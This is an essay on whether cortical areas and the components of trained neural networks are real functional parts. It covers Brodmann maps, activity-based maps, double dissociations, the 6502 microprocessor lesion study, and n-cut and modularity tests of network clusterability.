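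Researchers disagree about whether to replace the column. Horton and Adams doubt that the cortex has a common building block and would rather describe the circuits of each area in detail. Others still look for one and propose the "canonical microcircuit", a recurring pattern of connections between excitatory and inhibitory cell types in different layers. Haueis and Margulies argue that any replacement must avoid the column's problems, or the field will only have changed a label. The microcircuit avoids the problem of missing borders because it specifies neither borders nor size, and it allows neighbouring cells to respond differently. Nobody yet knows whether it holds across all mammals. It also loses some of the column's appeal, because a repeated wiring pattern does not divide the cortex into separate pieces.

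The criterion does not rule out the existence of columns. Haueis and Margulies accept that the word refers to various real structures, which are useful for testing imaging methods and studying development. A researcher who claims only that macaques have ocular dominance columns can keep the term, but one who calls those columns functional units still has to show what they do. The verdict also depends on which goal counts as central, and the criterion doesn't specify how many years or failed repairs make a failure persistent. The column is an easy case because researchers have studied it for seven decades. A module proposed in a language model last year would be much harder to judge.

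### Do brain areas have borders?

Korbinian Brodmann stained thin slices of brain and drew a line wherever the arrangement of cells (the cytoarchitecture) changed. He published the resulting map of the cortex in 1909. His human map has 52 areas, according to Nautilus' *The Brain Might Not Function Like We Thought It Did* (2026). A more recent map from the Human Connectome Project, which combines several kinds of measurement, has 180 in each hemisphere, according to WashU Medicine. A computer classifier found 96.6% of those areas in people whose scans had not contributed to the map, which is strong evidence that most of them are not peculiar to the original sample.

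Borders are nevertheless much clearer in some places than in others. The anatomists Percival Bailey and Gerhardt von Bonin thought the association areas, which do not deal directly with sensation or movement, were almost impossible to tell apart. *Convolutional Neural Networks for cytoarchitectonic brain mapping at large scale* (2020) rejects that view because anatomists can now find the borders reproducibly, but notes that the same area can differ more between two people than two neighbouring areas differ within one brain. Automatic methods do not settle how many areas there are either. *CytoNet* (2025) describes a model trained on images of human cortex at the scale of single cells. When its developers used several statistical criteria to choose the number of subdivisions, the criteria did not give one consistent number across regions and brains.

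Even a reliable border may not separate two functions. Hayden (2022), in *The pernicious danger of cortical brain maps*, argues that some areas are too large, because his laboratory found subregions within the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, that differ from each other at least as much as neighbouring areas do. He argues that areas are also too small, because information changes gradually along the chain of visual areas and some networks link areas far apart on the map. Early theories of economic choice assigned evaluation, comparison and selection to different regions, but most prefrontal regions turned out to take part in all three, and many individual cells there have mixed selectivity.

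Hayden also thinks that brain maps lead researchers to collect evidence that supports them. Researchers associate the dorsal anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, with detecting conflict between possible responses. People who study conflict therefore record there and people who study other things avoid it, so the region looks more specialised in the literature than it is. This is a plausible account of one bias, but the bias does not always prevent researchers from revising their maps. As Hayden notes, scientists first studied the visual system as a set of modules and changed their minds when the data did not fit. He also credits the modular approach with successes such as prosthetic devices that depend on knowing where the motor cortex is.

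Published comparisons give mixed support to critics' further claim that cytoarchitecture and connectivity, the two features that supposedly determine what a piece of cortex does, seldom yield the same borders. *Connectivity Fingerprints* defends areas on the ground that each has its own profile of connections, and describes a sharp change in that profile at a border in the parietal cortex. In *Parcellation of the primary cerebral cortices based on local connectivity profiles*, divisions based on connections overlapped with the cytoarchitectonic ones by about 77 to 83% in the primary motor and auditory cortex, but by only 51 to 59% in the primary somatosensory cortex. A review, *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*, found strong agreement for several areas and disagreement in the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain.

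Part of the disagreement comes from which connections researchers use to draw the map. *A parcellation scheme of mouse isocortex based on reversals in connectivity gradients* presents a map that does not separate the primary sensory areas, because it uses only connections within the cortex. Those areas are distinguished mainly by their input from the thalamus, a relay station below the cortex. So there is no single connectivity map to compare with cytoarchitecture.

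### Maps drawn from activity

In *A prefrontal cortex map based on single-neuron activity*, Le Merre, Heining and colleagues (2026) at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm recorded 24,248 neurons in awake mice, 52% of them in the prefrontal cortex. They measured how fast each cell fired when nothing was happening, how irregular the gaps between its spikes were, and how well one gap predicted the next. They then sorted the cells into eight categories by firing pattern.

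Anatomy and activity partly agreed at a coarse scale. Most prefrontal subregions had an excess of cells that fired slowly and regularly, whereas the thalamus and hippocampus had an excess of cells that fired in bursts. Le Merre and colleagues then divided the prefrontal cortex into 42 patches of about 200 cells each and grouped the patches into modules by their mix of firing categories. One module matched an anatomical subregion, the infralimbic area. The others crossed anatomical borders, and some appeared in several separate places. Responses to a tone did not follow the borders either.

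Le Merre and colleagues also analysed recordings by the International Brain Laboratory from mice that turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. Of 16,148 prefrontal cells, 105 had activity that differed with the side on which the image appeared, 1,109 with the direction in which the mouse was about to turn the wheel, and 2,868 with whether the mouse received a reward or a burst of noise. The 1,109 choice cells were concentrated in one continuous territory spanning parts of several subregions. They were more common in patches that rank high in a hierarchy other researchers had worked out from connections (a correlation of 0.48). Le Merre and colleagues conclude that connectivity shapes prefrontal activity more than cytoarchitecture does.

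A correlation of 0.48 means that the hierarchy accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation between patches. The recordings came mostly from deep layers and sampled some subregions thinly, which could have hidden small modules. In the press account, Marie Carlén, who led the work, says the findings "challenge the traditional way of defining brain regions". They do for the mouse prefrontal cortex, but they don't supply a new set of regions. When the team compared the maps of spontaneous firing with the maps of responses to tones and to the task, no pair matched closely, so an analyst who wanted to divide the prefrontal cortex by activity would have to choose which kind of activity to use.

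Anatomical borders matter more in other parts of the mouse cortex. For *Neural activity profiles reveal overlapping, intermingled subpopulations spanning area borders*, Salimian, Grier and Kaufman (2026) imaged 39,398 neurons in five sensory and motor regions while mice reached for water at 15 positions. Response profiles often changed abruptly at the borders, with sharper tuning on the motor side. Yet when they grouped cells by profile, each group spread over several regions, and cells from different groups lay side by side, so no line on the surface of the cortex could separate the groups.

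Many researchers expected better scans of the human brain to make functional and anatomical maps agree more closely. Gordon, Rajesh and colleagues say they expected this too, but in *Parallel processing chains span cytoarchitectures to organize association cortex* they report that the mismatch grew. They scanned 27 people repeatedly and looked for places whose activity rises and falls together. They found that most of the association cortex consists of small patches linked into chains. The patches subdivide cytoarchitectonic areas, and a single chain runs through several areas. Averaging over people blurs the chains, which may be why earlier studies found larger regions that looked more like Brodmann's. The chains are absent at birth and appear in the first year of life.

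Functional maps can also change within one person. *Structure–function relationships across scales* describes borders that shift with the task, reliably enough that researchers can tell from the map what the person was doing. A region whose members change with the task is not a stable unit, even if each version of it is real during its task.

### Faces and language

The cortex still has specialised parts. The temporal lobes of humans and macaques contain patches a few millimetres across that respond selectively to faces. Gordon and colleagues describe a partly ordered sequence in which early patches respond to features and particular views, later ones to a face from any angle, and still later ones to identity and familiarity. Hayden considers face patches an important discovery, but uses them as evidence against areas as units of the cortex because they are smaller than the areas on most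 maps.

The language network is a larger candidate unit. In a 2024 review, Evelina Fedorenko, Anna Ivanova and Tamar Regev argued that it is a natural kind, a category that exists regardless of how people classify things, like a chemical element. The network consists of regions in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Researchers find it by comparing a person's brain activity in response to sentences and to strings of made-up words. Its regions are strongly interconnected and respond to both speech and writing, but hardly at all to arithmetic or music. Damage to the network impairs language, but some people with severe language loss can still do arithmetic.

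The case for the language network avoids several weaknesses of the case for the column. It starts from a function, locates the network separately in each person, and includes evidence of what fails after damage. It also doesn't depend on cytoarchitecture, so the disputes over Brodmann's borders mostly don't affect it. It supports a unit at the scale of the network. The regions inside the network have proved hard to tell apart by function, since most of them respond to both word meanings and sentence structure. Gordon and colleagues find chains of small patches within the language network, interleaved with chains that belong to other networks. If both accounts are right, the best-supported functional unit in the human association cortex is scattered over many separate pieces of tissue that someone looking only at the anatomy would not have grouped together.

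## What would show that a part is real and not imposed by the analyst

Researchers who group scattered patches of cortex into one language network could have grouped them in many other ways. The same is true of anyone who groups the neurons of a trained network. A sceptic can turn this freedom into a general argument against intermediate-scale units:

1. An analyst can divide any large system in many ways.
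2. Clustering methods, which sort items into groups by similarity, return groups from any data.
3. The division an analyst ends up with reflects the analyst's tasks and tools.
4. So finding a division is no evidence that the system has those parts.

The first premise is plainly true. There are 115,975 ways to sort just ten neurons into groups.

Many popular clustering methods return groups even when the data contain none. In k-means, for example, the analyst chooses a number k, and the algorithm returns k groups. If the data are a thousand points scattered evenly over a square and k is 4, it divides the square into four compact regions, although there are no gaps between them. Some other methods can report that they found no groups.

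The parts an analyst finds depend partly on the analyst's interests. Bau and colleagues, for example, ranked a network's units by their importance for recognizing ski resorts, and a ranking for beaches would have given a different list. Kästner and Crook describe the functional parts of a network as robust patterns that are relevant to an investigator's goals. On this account, the goals determine which patterns are worth finding, but whether a pattern exists depends on the network.

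The sceptic's conclusion follows only if the sole evidence for a division is that some method returned it. Evidence supports a hypothesis when it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. K-means set to find four groups returns four whether or not the data contain real groups, so getting four groups is not evidence that they are real. Suppose real parts pass some test 80% of the time and arbitrary groups pass it 5% of the time. A pass is then 16 times as likely for a real part, and someone who gave the group a 10% chance of being real should raise that to 64%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for a language model. But any test that arbitrary groups would usually fail is enough to block the sceptic's conclusion.

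### Near-decomposability

To design such tests, we need some idea of what makes a division real. Simon gave one in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). A system is nearly decomposable if it consists of groups whose members interact strongly with one another and weakly, though not negligibly, with everything else.

Simon's example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, but the partitions between cubicles within a room insulate poorly. The table gives made-up values for two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Each number is the rate at which one cubicle warms or cools another, in degrees per hour for each degree of difference in temperature between them.

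| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0 | 0.02 |
| B1 | 0.02 | 0 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | – |

Suppose the cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees in room A and at 14 and 8 degrees in room B. After three hours, cubicles in the same room differ by less than 0.03 degrees, but the rooms are still about 12 degrees apart. After five days, the rooms differ by about 0.1 degrees. Each room behaves almost independently of the other in the short run, and in the long run depends only on the other's average temperature. So after the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures.

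There are fifteen ways to sort four cubicles into groups, and only one keeps every strong coupling inside a group and every weak coupling outside. Listing the cubicles in a different order would break up the blocks of large numbers in the table, but it wouldn't change the couplings. If all the couplings were equal, no order would produce blocks. The sceptic's first premise is therefore true of this building, but one division is still better than the other fourteen for a reason that doesn't depend on the analyst.

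The analyst chooses how weak the outside couplings must be. Simon sets a small upper limit, ε, and fewer systems qualify as ε shrinks. In chemistry the choice is easy because bond strengths fall into separate bands. Covalent bonds take roughly 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole to break, and hydrogen bonds take about 10. An ε just below the strength of a covalent bond divides matter into molecules. If the couplings in a trained network ranged smoothly from weak to strong, each ε would give different parts, which would support the sceptic's view that the analyst imposes them.

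Trained networks also fit the definition less neatly than buildings do. The couplings in the heat example are fixed, but one neuron's influence on another can vary with the input, because a ReLU neuron passes nothing on when its output is zero. Simon noted a different complication in economies, where consumption is strongly linked to most other subsystems and needs separate treatment. In a transformer, the list of numbers to which every layer adds its results is similarly linked to most other parts.

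### Robustness

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, proposed a way to separate real things from artefacts of a method. Researchers examine a thing by several independent means, look for what stays the same, work out when it does, and explain the cases where it does not. If independent methods detect the thing, it is robust and more credibly real.

If three methods each have a 20% chance of reporting a border that does not exist, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three report it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. When the steps of a study depend on one another, each added step makes the result less reliable. A study might choose prompts, record activations, extract features, cluster them and label the clusters. If each of these five steps is 90% reliable, the chance that all of them go right is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

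Agreement between methods is good evidence that a part is real only if the methods are independent. Wimsatt warns of "illusory robustness" when researchers wrongly assume that they are. For example, three clustering algorithms applied to the same activations share any fault in the prompts that produced them. If there is a 10% chance that the prompts mislead every algorithm run on those activations, adding more algorithms cannot reduce the chance of a joint error below 10%. Clustering and ablation are a better pair, because clustering relies on observing the network and ablation involves interfering with it.

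### Five tests

The premise about clustering needs to be tested against a null model, a randomised version of the data that keeps some of its properties and destroys the structure under test. An analyst could shuffle each neuron's activations across inputs, cluster the result, and repeat this 1,000 times. If only three of the shuffled sets cluster as tightly as the real data, chance is a poor explanation for the real clusters. But a smooth gradient with no borders could also pass this test, so passing shows that the data have structure but not that it consists of parts. The result also depends on which properties the shuffling preserves, which is a particular problem for graphs.

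A division should also recur when researchers change the seed or the data, since it might otherwise be an accident of one training run or one set of prompts. This is hard to check because neuron 12 in one run has no fixed counterpart in another, so researchers have to match groups by what they do. Recurrence alone is not evidence of a function. Ocular dominance columns recur in macaques, though nobody has established what they are for, and layers recur in every run because engineers put them there. A part that doesn't recur may still be real, since two networks may solve the same problem with different parts.

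Third, different methods should agree on a part's borders, which is Wimsatt's criterion applied to a division. Agreement makes it unlikely that one method created the border, but it doesn't show what the part does. Le Merre and colleagues' activity maps of the mouse prefrontal cortex did badly on this test.

If a group is a real functional part, ablating it should impair some abilities much more than others, and impair them more than ablating random groups of the same size does. This is the only one of the five tests that directly shows which of the network's abilities depend on the group. It does not show that the group is a single part, because an ablation could remove half of one part and a third of another.

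Finally, a description using the proposed parts should predict or explain more than an equally simple description using arbitrary groups. One thermometer per room passes this test. Thermometers that averaged A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 would fail because they would hide the difference between the rooms. But good prediction does not establish working parts, as the gas pressure example showed, and measuring the gain formally is a separate problem.

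### What selective damage can show

Neuropsychologists have the longest experience with studying the effects of damage. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another, which suggests that the damaged part serves only the impaired task. The same result can occur because one task is harder. Suppose a network has 100 interchangeable units, and an easy task needs 40 of them for full accuracy while a hard task needs 80. Below those numbers, accuracy falls in proportion to the units that remain. Removing any 40 units then impairs the hard task and spares the easy one, even though both tasks use the same pool.

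| Units removed | Units left | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 40 | 100% | 50% |
| 80 | 20 | 50% | 25% |

The network never had a module for the hard task, but after losing 60 units it looks as if it has lost half of one.

A double dissociation rules out the explanation that both tasks draw on a single pool of units. For example, removing group P might leave the easy task at 100% and the hard task at 50%, while removing group Q leaves the easy task at 50% and the hard task at 100%. A single pool could not produce the second result, because a score of 50% on the easy task would mean only 20 units were left, and with 20 units the score on the hard task would be 25%.

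Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, traces the idea to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber in 1955 and gives an example from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had damage to the left parietal lobe, learned new material normally but could recall only the first of two digits. These two cases counted strongly against the view, dominant in the 1960s, that everything enters long-term memory through short-term memory.

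To show that two tasks depend on separate parts, a double dissociation must compare the patients on each task. The first patient must do better than the second on task 1 and worse than the second on task 2. Damage to a single pool of units cannot produce that pattern, provided that losing more units never improves performance. Tim Shallice pointed out that it is not enough for one patient to do better on task 1 than on task 2 while another does the opposite. In a single pool, mild damage might leave scores of 95% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, and severe damage might leave 5% and 20%. These two profiles are opposite, but the first patient is better at both tasks.

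Even a strict double dissociation has several possible explanations. Both tasks might use the same two parts but depend on them to different degrees. Or there might be no separate parts. For example, one person with damage to the visual cortex might see well at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another the reverse, even though the cortex maps the visual field continuously. Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports separate parts when they are the best explanation, and denies that neuropsychologists ever relied on it as proof.

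### Plaut's network

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) used a network that pronounces written words by way of their meanings to show that opposite patterns of impairment in two patients need not come from damage to separate modules. One patient, CAV, read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while another, PW, read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones, which might suggest that the brain has a separate module for each kind of word.

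In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) trained a network on 20 concrete words, such as "tart", and 20 abstract ones, such as "tact". Every word uses two pathways. The direct pathway runs from the letters through an intermediate layer to units that represent features of meaning. The clean-up pathway runs from these meaning units to a small set of further units and back, and corrects an approximate meaning to the exact one.

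When Plaut and Shallice removed 20% of the connections from the letters to the intermediate layer, the network read an average of 53% of the concrete words and 25% of the abstract ones. When they removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it read 28% of the concrete words and 43% of the abstract ones. Those averages meet the stricter definition of a double dissociation, yet the network has no module for either kind of word.

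The proposed explanation is that concrete words had more features of meaning, which drove the clean-up units strongly. Concrete words therefore benefited more from clean-up and better withstood damage to the direct pathway. Abstract words relied mainly on the direct pathway, and many of them survived when most of the clean-up was gone. The activations partly confirmed this. Clean-up units were close to fully on or fully off for concrete words, but stayed near the middle for abstract ones. A second prediction was that, before clean-up, the network's representations of abstract words would be more organised by meaning than those of concrete words, but they were less organised.

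One limit of the demonstration is that, on average, both lesions seriously impaired the reading of both concrete and abstract words, since the intact network had read all 40. Bullinaria also argues, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, that the disagreement is largely about the word "module", because the two pathways do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. The lesions therefore detected a real division in the network, but it would be a mistake to label its two sides "concrete" and "abstract".

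Variation between lesions of the same size is a more serious problem. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) report in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that random damage to either of Plaut's pathways could harm either abstract or concrete words more, depending on which connections it hit. They repeated the experiment with a simpler network that has only two sets of connections, one from letters to meanings and one among the meaning units. They trained ten versions and made ten copies of each to simulate 100 patients. Damage to the first set usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some patients showed the reverse. Damage to the second set almost always hurt concrete words more.

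Malharin and colleagues counted any imbalance between the two kinds of word, however small, so some of the reversed cases may be random variation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* explains the apparent double dissociations in another network with a single mechanism this way: they came from the two tails of a bell curve. Researchers who report only their most striking patients or ablations are selecting cases from those tails. They can avoid this by reporting the results of every lesion they tried.

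Accidental double dissociations are more likely in small networks, because a single unit can matter enough to act as a module. In Bullinaria's simulations of regular and irregular mappings, apparent double dissociations disappeared as the networks grew, and only single dissociations remained. He recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires, whereas Plaut's network had only ten in each hidden or clean-up layer. This should be less of a problem in large language models, but size is no guarantee, since removing a few weights made some models collapse.

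### A microprocessor with known parts

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system whose parts are known, a simulation of the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari game console used a nearly identical version. The chip's 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, form logic gates. The gates form larger blocks, such as registers, which hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit, which adds and subtracts them. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They ran only the start of each because the simulation was slow.

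The lesion study disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was necessary for only one or two games. A researcher who did not know the chip's design might conclude that some of these transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. In fact they help carry out simple operations such as addition, and a different set of games would probably have produced a different list of apparently game-specific transistors.

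Their other analyses had mixed results:

| Analysis | What it found | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering transistors by their connections | Several "types", including some that store information and some that invert signals | All the transistors are physically of one type |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong tuning to brightness in a few | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
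| Correlating the activity of 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, strong ones across the whole set | Very simple interactions produce this pattern |
| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms that differ by region, much as in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator does not affect the registers | Each affects the other |
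| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

Many of these findings are true, and some would pass one of the five tests. The correlations across the 64 transistors were stronger than those in a null model that Jonas and Kording made by shuffling the data, but they do not identify a register or an adder. The lesion results were misleading because each game involves many operations, so a transistor that is necessary for one game may not be specific to that game. Jonas and Kording think that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one operation. The same caution applies to a language model's "translation neurons" or "coding neurons", because translation and coding also involve many operations.

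The analogy between the brain and the chip faces several objections. Brains are noisy, have much more redundancy than the chip, and do far more in parallel. A typical nerve cell has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. The brain also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but reply that most of them should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has one kind of component and no randomness, and complete data on it are available.

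Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises the further objection that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules, as the chip does. If it does not, a method that recovers the chip's modules could still be wrong for the brain. But this objection gives no reason to trust methods that fail on the chip.

Single transistors are also poor targets when looking for larger parts. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable, describes a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and correctly finds that the display depends on the video card. Jonas and Kording agree that removing a whole graphics chip might roughly separate functions, but they do not count this as understanding. Finding the video card is still a success if the question is whether a system has parts. Their study is therefore better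 evidence that these methods fail to explain how a system works than that they cannot find its larger parts.

Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose parts are known before trusting them on systems whose parts are unknown. Researchers could build a known division into an artificial network and check whether a method recovers it.

### Several real divisions

The sceptic's argument relies partly on the assumption that at most one division of a system can be real, which pluralists reject. Craver points out that Camillo Golgi, who stained nerve cells, and Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who studied electrical impulses in the squid's giant axon, were all investigating cells but would have listed different parts. Golgi was interested in a cell's shape and organs, while Hodgkin and Huxley needed the membrane and the currents that cross it. The two lists are compatible, and neither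 is arbitrary.

The microprocessor can also be divided into real parts in more than one way. Engineers can divide it into blocks such as registers and the arithmetic unit, or group its transistors by the job each does in a circuit, such as storing or inverting a signal. The same transistor can belong to both a register and the storage group. Clustering by connections recovered something closer to the grouping by job, so it was wrong only if the aim was to find the blocks.

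On the pluralist reply, the existence of many possible divisions does not imply that none is real, but each one still has to pass the tests separately. The reply also makes disagreement between methods harder to interpret, because two maps with different borders might both be artefacts or both be correct. If both are correct, each should recur in new data and predict something the other does not, such as which abilities will fail after a particular ablation. Researchers need to state those predictions before running the experiment, or they could explain away any disagreement as the discovery of another real division.

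## Modules defined by connections

The weights of a trained network are the natural counterpart of Simon's fixed heat couplings. An analyst can group neurons by their weights without first choosing tasks or prompts. A structural module is a group of neurons with strong weights to one another and weak weights to the rest of the network. Most experiments on structural modules date from before 2025 and used small networks or image classifiers. Work on transformers is more recent and less extensive.

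### Turning a network into a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, and each link can have a strength. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated every neuron as a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. They used the size of each weight as the strength of its link, so weights of 3 and −3 give identical links. The graph leaves out the offsets. Links run only between adjacent layers, so two neurons in the same layer can end up in one group only if they share neighbours.

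Filan and colleagues scored each division of the graph by its normalised cut, or n-cut. For groups X₁ to Xₖ:

n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

W is the total strength of the links that leave a group. The volume, vol, adds up the strengths of all links at each member of the group, so a link between two members counts twice. A low n-cut means a clean division. If we pick a group at random, then pick one of its members' links with probability proportional to its strength, the n-cut divided by k is the probability that the link leads out of the group.

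Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan's modularity, Q, is the most popular alternative. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, give it as a sum over groups:

Q = Σ [eᵢ/m − (dᵢ/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the graph, eᵢ is the number inside group i, and dᵢ is the sum of its members' link counts. The second term is the share of links expected inside the group if every node kept its number of links but the links were placed at random. A higher score means a better division into groups, and a graph treated as one big group scores 0.

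Take two triangles joined by one link. There are seven links, three of them inside each triangle. The members of a triangle have two, two and three links, so d = 7. Cutting the graph at the joining link gives

Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36

and an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7, about 0.29. If we move one end of the joining link into the other group, Q falls to 0.12 and the n-cut rises to 0.7, so both measures favour the obvious division.

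A large graph can be divided in too many ways to try them all, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering. This method calculates k coordinates for each neuron so that strongly linked neurons tend to lie close together, then runs k-means on the coordinates. They set k to 12. K-means would return 12 groups for any network, so the evidence of modules has to come from the n-cut.

### Trained networks against shuffled ones

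The simplest networks in the study had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Filan and colleagues varied two parts of the training, dropout and pruning. Dropout switched off a random half of the neurons at each step, and pruning gradually removed the smallest weights until 90% were gone. They included pruning because pressure to limit connections may make biological networks modular.

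For each trained network, they made 50 copies with the weights of every layer shuffled, and clustered the copies in the same way. A shuffled copy has the same weights as the original, but in different places. These are the averages for five networks of each kind trained on digits:

| Training | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
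| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the n-cut by more than 1, but most of that drop also appears in the shuffled copies, so most of it comes from having fewer weights rather than from where they are. The gap in n-cut between trained and shuffled networks is a better measure of structure. It was 0.15 for plain training, 0.30 with pruning, and 0.90 with pruning and dropout together. The effect of dropout is surprising because dropout discourages neurons from relying on a few inputs, so one might expect it to spread connections out.

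Even the most clusterable of these networks were far from modular in the everyday sense. An n-cut of 8.35 for 12 groups means that a link picked as described above leads out of its group 70% of the time, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the 2021 study, described its trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

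Results also depended on the method of training. Some engineers penalise large weights to prevent overfitting. With one common penalty, L1, no trained network had a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies. After pruning, the shuffled copies had an average n-cut of 2.72, against 10.06 for the trained networks. With another penalty, L2, Filan and colleagues sometimes found n-cuts near zero, apparently because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. They discarded those networks and trained new ones, since a low n-cut caused by a few stray neurons is little evidence of how most of the network is organised. The shuffled L1 networks may have low n-cuts for the same reason.

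Small convolutional networks seldom had lower n-cuts than their shuffles. A mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, did so reliably only with both dropout and pruning. Six large classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, all had lower n-cuts than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles. But the difference could be very small. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, while its shuffles averaged 4.185. Chance doesn't explain such a consistent difference, but the gap is too small to suggest that the network has separate parts.

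Filan and colleagues got similar results with 4, 7 and 10 groups, but when they divided the networks into only two groups, none of the 40 they tested was more clusterable than its shuffled versions.

### What the clusters come from

Filan and colleagues tested whether the training procedure produces clusters whatever the data, and found that clusters appear when a network learns something. They first trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels. The networks could not learn the labels, and none became more clusterable than its shuffles. When they used only 3,000 noise images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clusterable than their shuffles, with an average n-cut of 8.75 after pruning.

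The same experiment weakens the case for treating clusters as functional parts. The networks that memorised noise were about as clusterable as those that learned to recognise digits, although fitting random labels involves no obvious sub-tasks for separate modules to carry out.

Other tests gave mixed support to the idea that clusters reflect separate computations. In one, each image contained two digits side by side. Some networks were trained to name the digit when both were the same, and others to give the last digit of the sum of two unrelated digits. Addition should favour separate groups for the two halves of the image. After pruning, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was 0.72 for addition and 0.11 for naming. With images of clothing, the contrast was much weaker, at 0.41 and 0.35. In another test, networks were trained both to classify digits and to count vertical lines.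 If each kind of image had its own region, these networks should have been more clusterable than networks trained on either kind alone, but their scores fell in between.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested more directly whether the clusters have specific functions. They split each cluster by layer and compared every piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They deleted each group and measured the loss of accuracy. They also generated an image that excited the whole group as strongly as possible, reasoning that neurons which detect related things should all respond to one image.

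In every network where they deleted groups, unusually many clusters ranked near the top for importance, but the average cluster was not consistently more important than a random group. On a scale where 1 means the same as random groups, clusters drawn from the weights of the whole network averaged 1.21 for importance in VGG-16, a large ImageNet classifier, but only 0.68 in a smaller network of the same family trained on CIFAR-10. The generated images gave more consistent results, usually exciting clusters more strongly than random groups.

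However, the clusters did not specialise in particular classes. Deleting a real cluster tended to produce a smaller gap between the most and least affected classes than deleting a random group of neurons did. This may be because clusters detect properties that many classes share, as Bau and colleagues' snow and tree detectors do. But the method does not identify what a cluster detects, and Hod and colleagues recommend using it to find groups that deserve a closer look. Grouping neurons by the correlation of their activity instead of by their weights made no clear difference.

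### Faults of community detection

Network scientists call the search for such groups community detection and have used it on graphs of friendships, genes and many other things. Its known faults also apply to neural networks.

Random graphs can have a high Q. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral) considers a graph of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of being linked. If we divide the nodes at random into seven groups, each group contains about eight internal links. But there are so many possible divisions that one of them typically has about 36 internal links per group. That division has a Q of about 0.49, higher than that of the two triangles, although the graph has no structure.

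Very different divisions of the same network can score almost equally. Good and colleagues show that in a graph with k equally large modules, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/k², or 0.005 when there are 20 modules. If those 20 modules are linked in a chain, there are 2¹⁹ ways, about half a million, to merge neighbours into larger groups, and many of these score close to the best. In three real metabolic networks, high-scoring divisions differed even in the make-up of the largest modules.

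Two divisions of a network can also score almost equally well because they reflect different kinds of real structure. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (Peel, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) discusses a karate club of 34 members that split after a dispute. One good division of the friendship network follows the two factions, and another separates leaders from followers. Which division scores higher depends on whether the statistical model allows for some members having many more friends than others.

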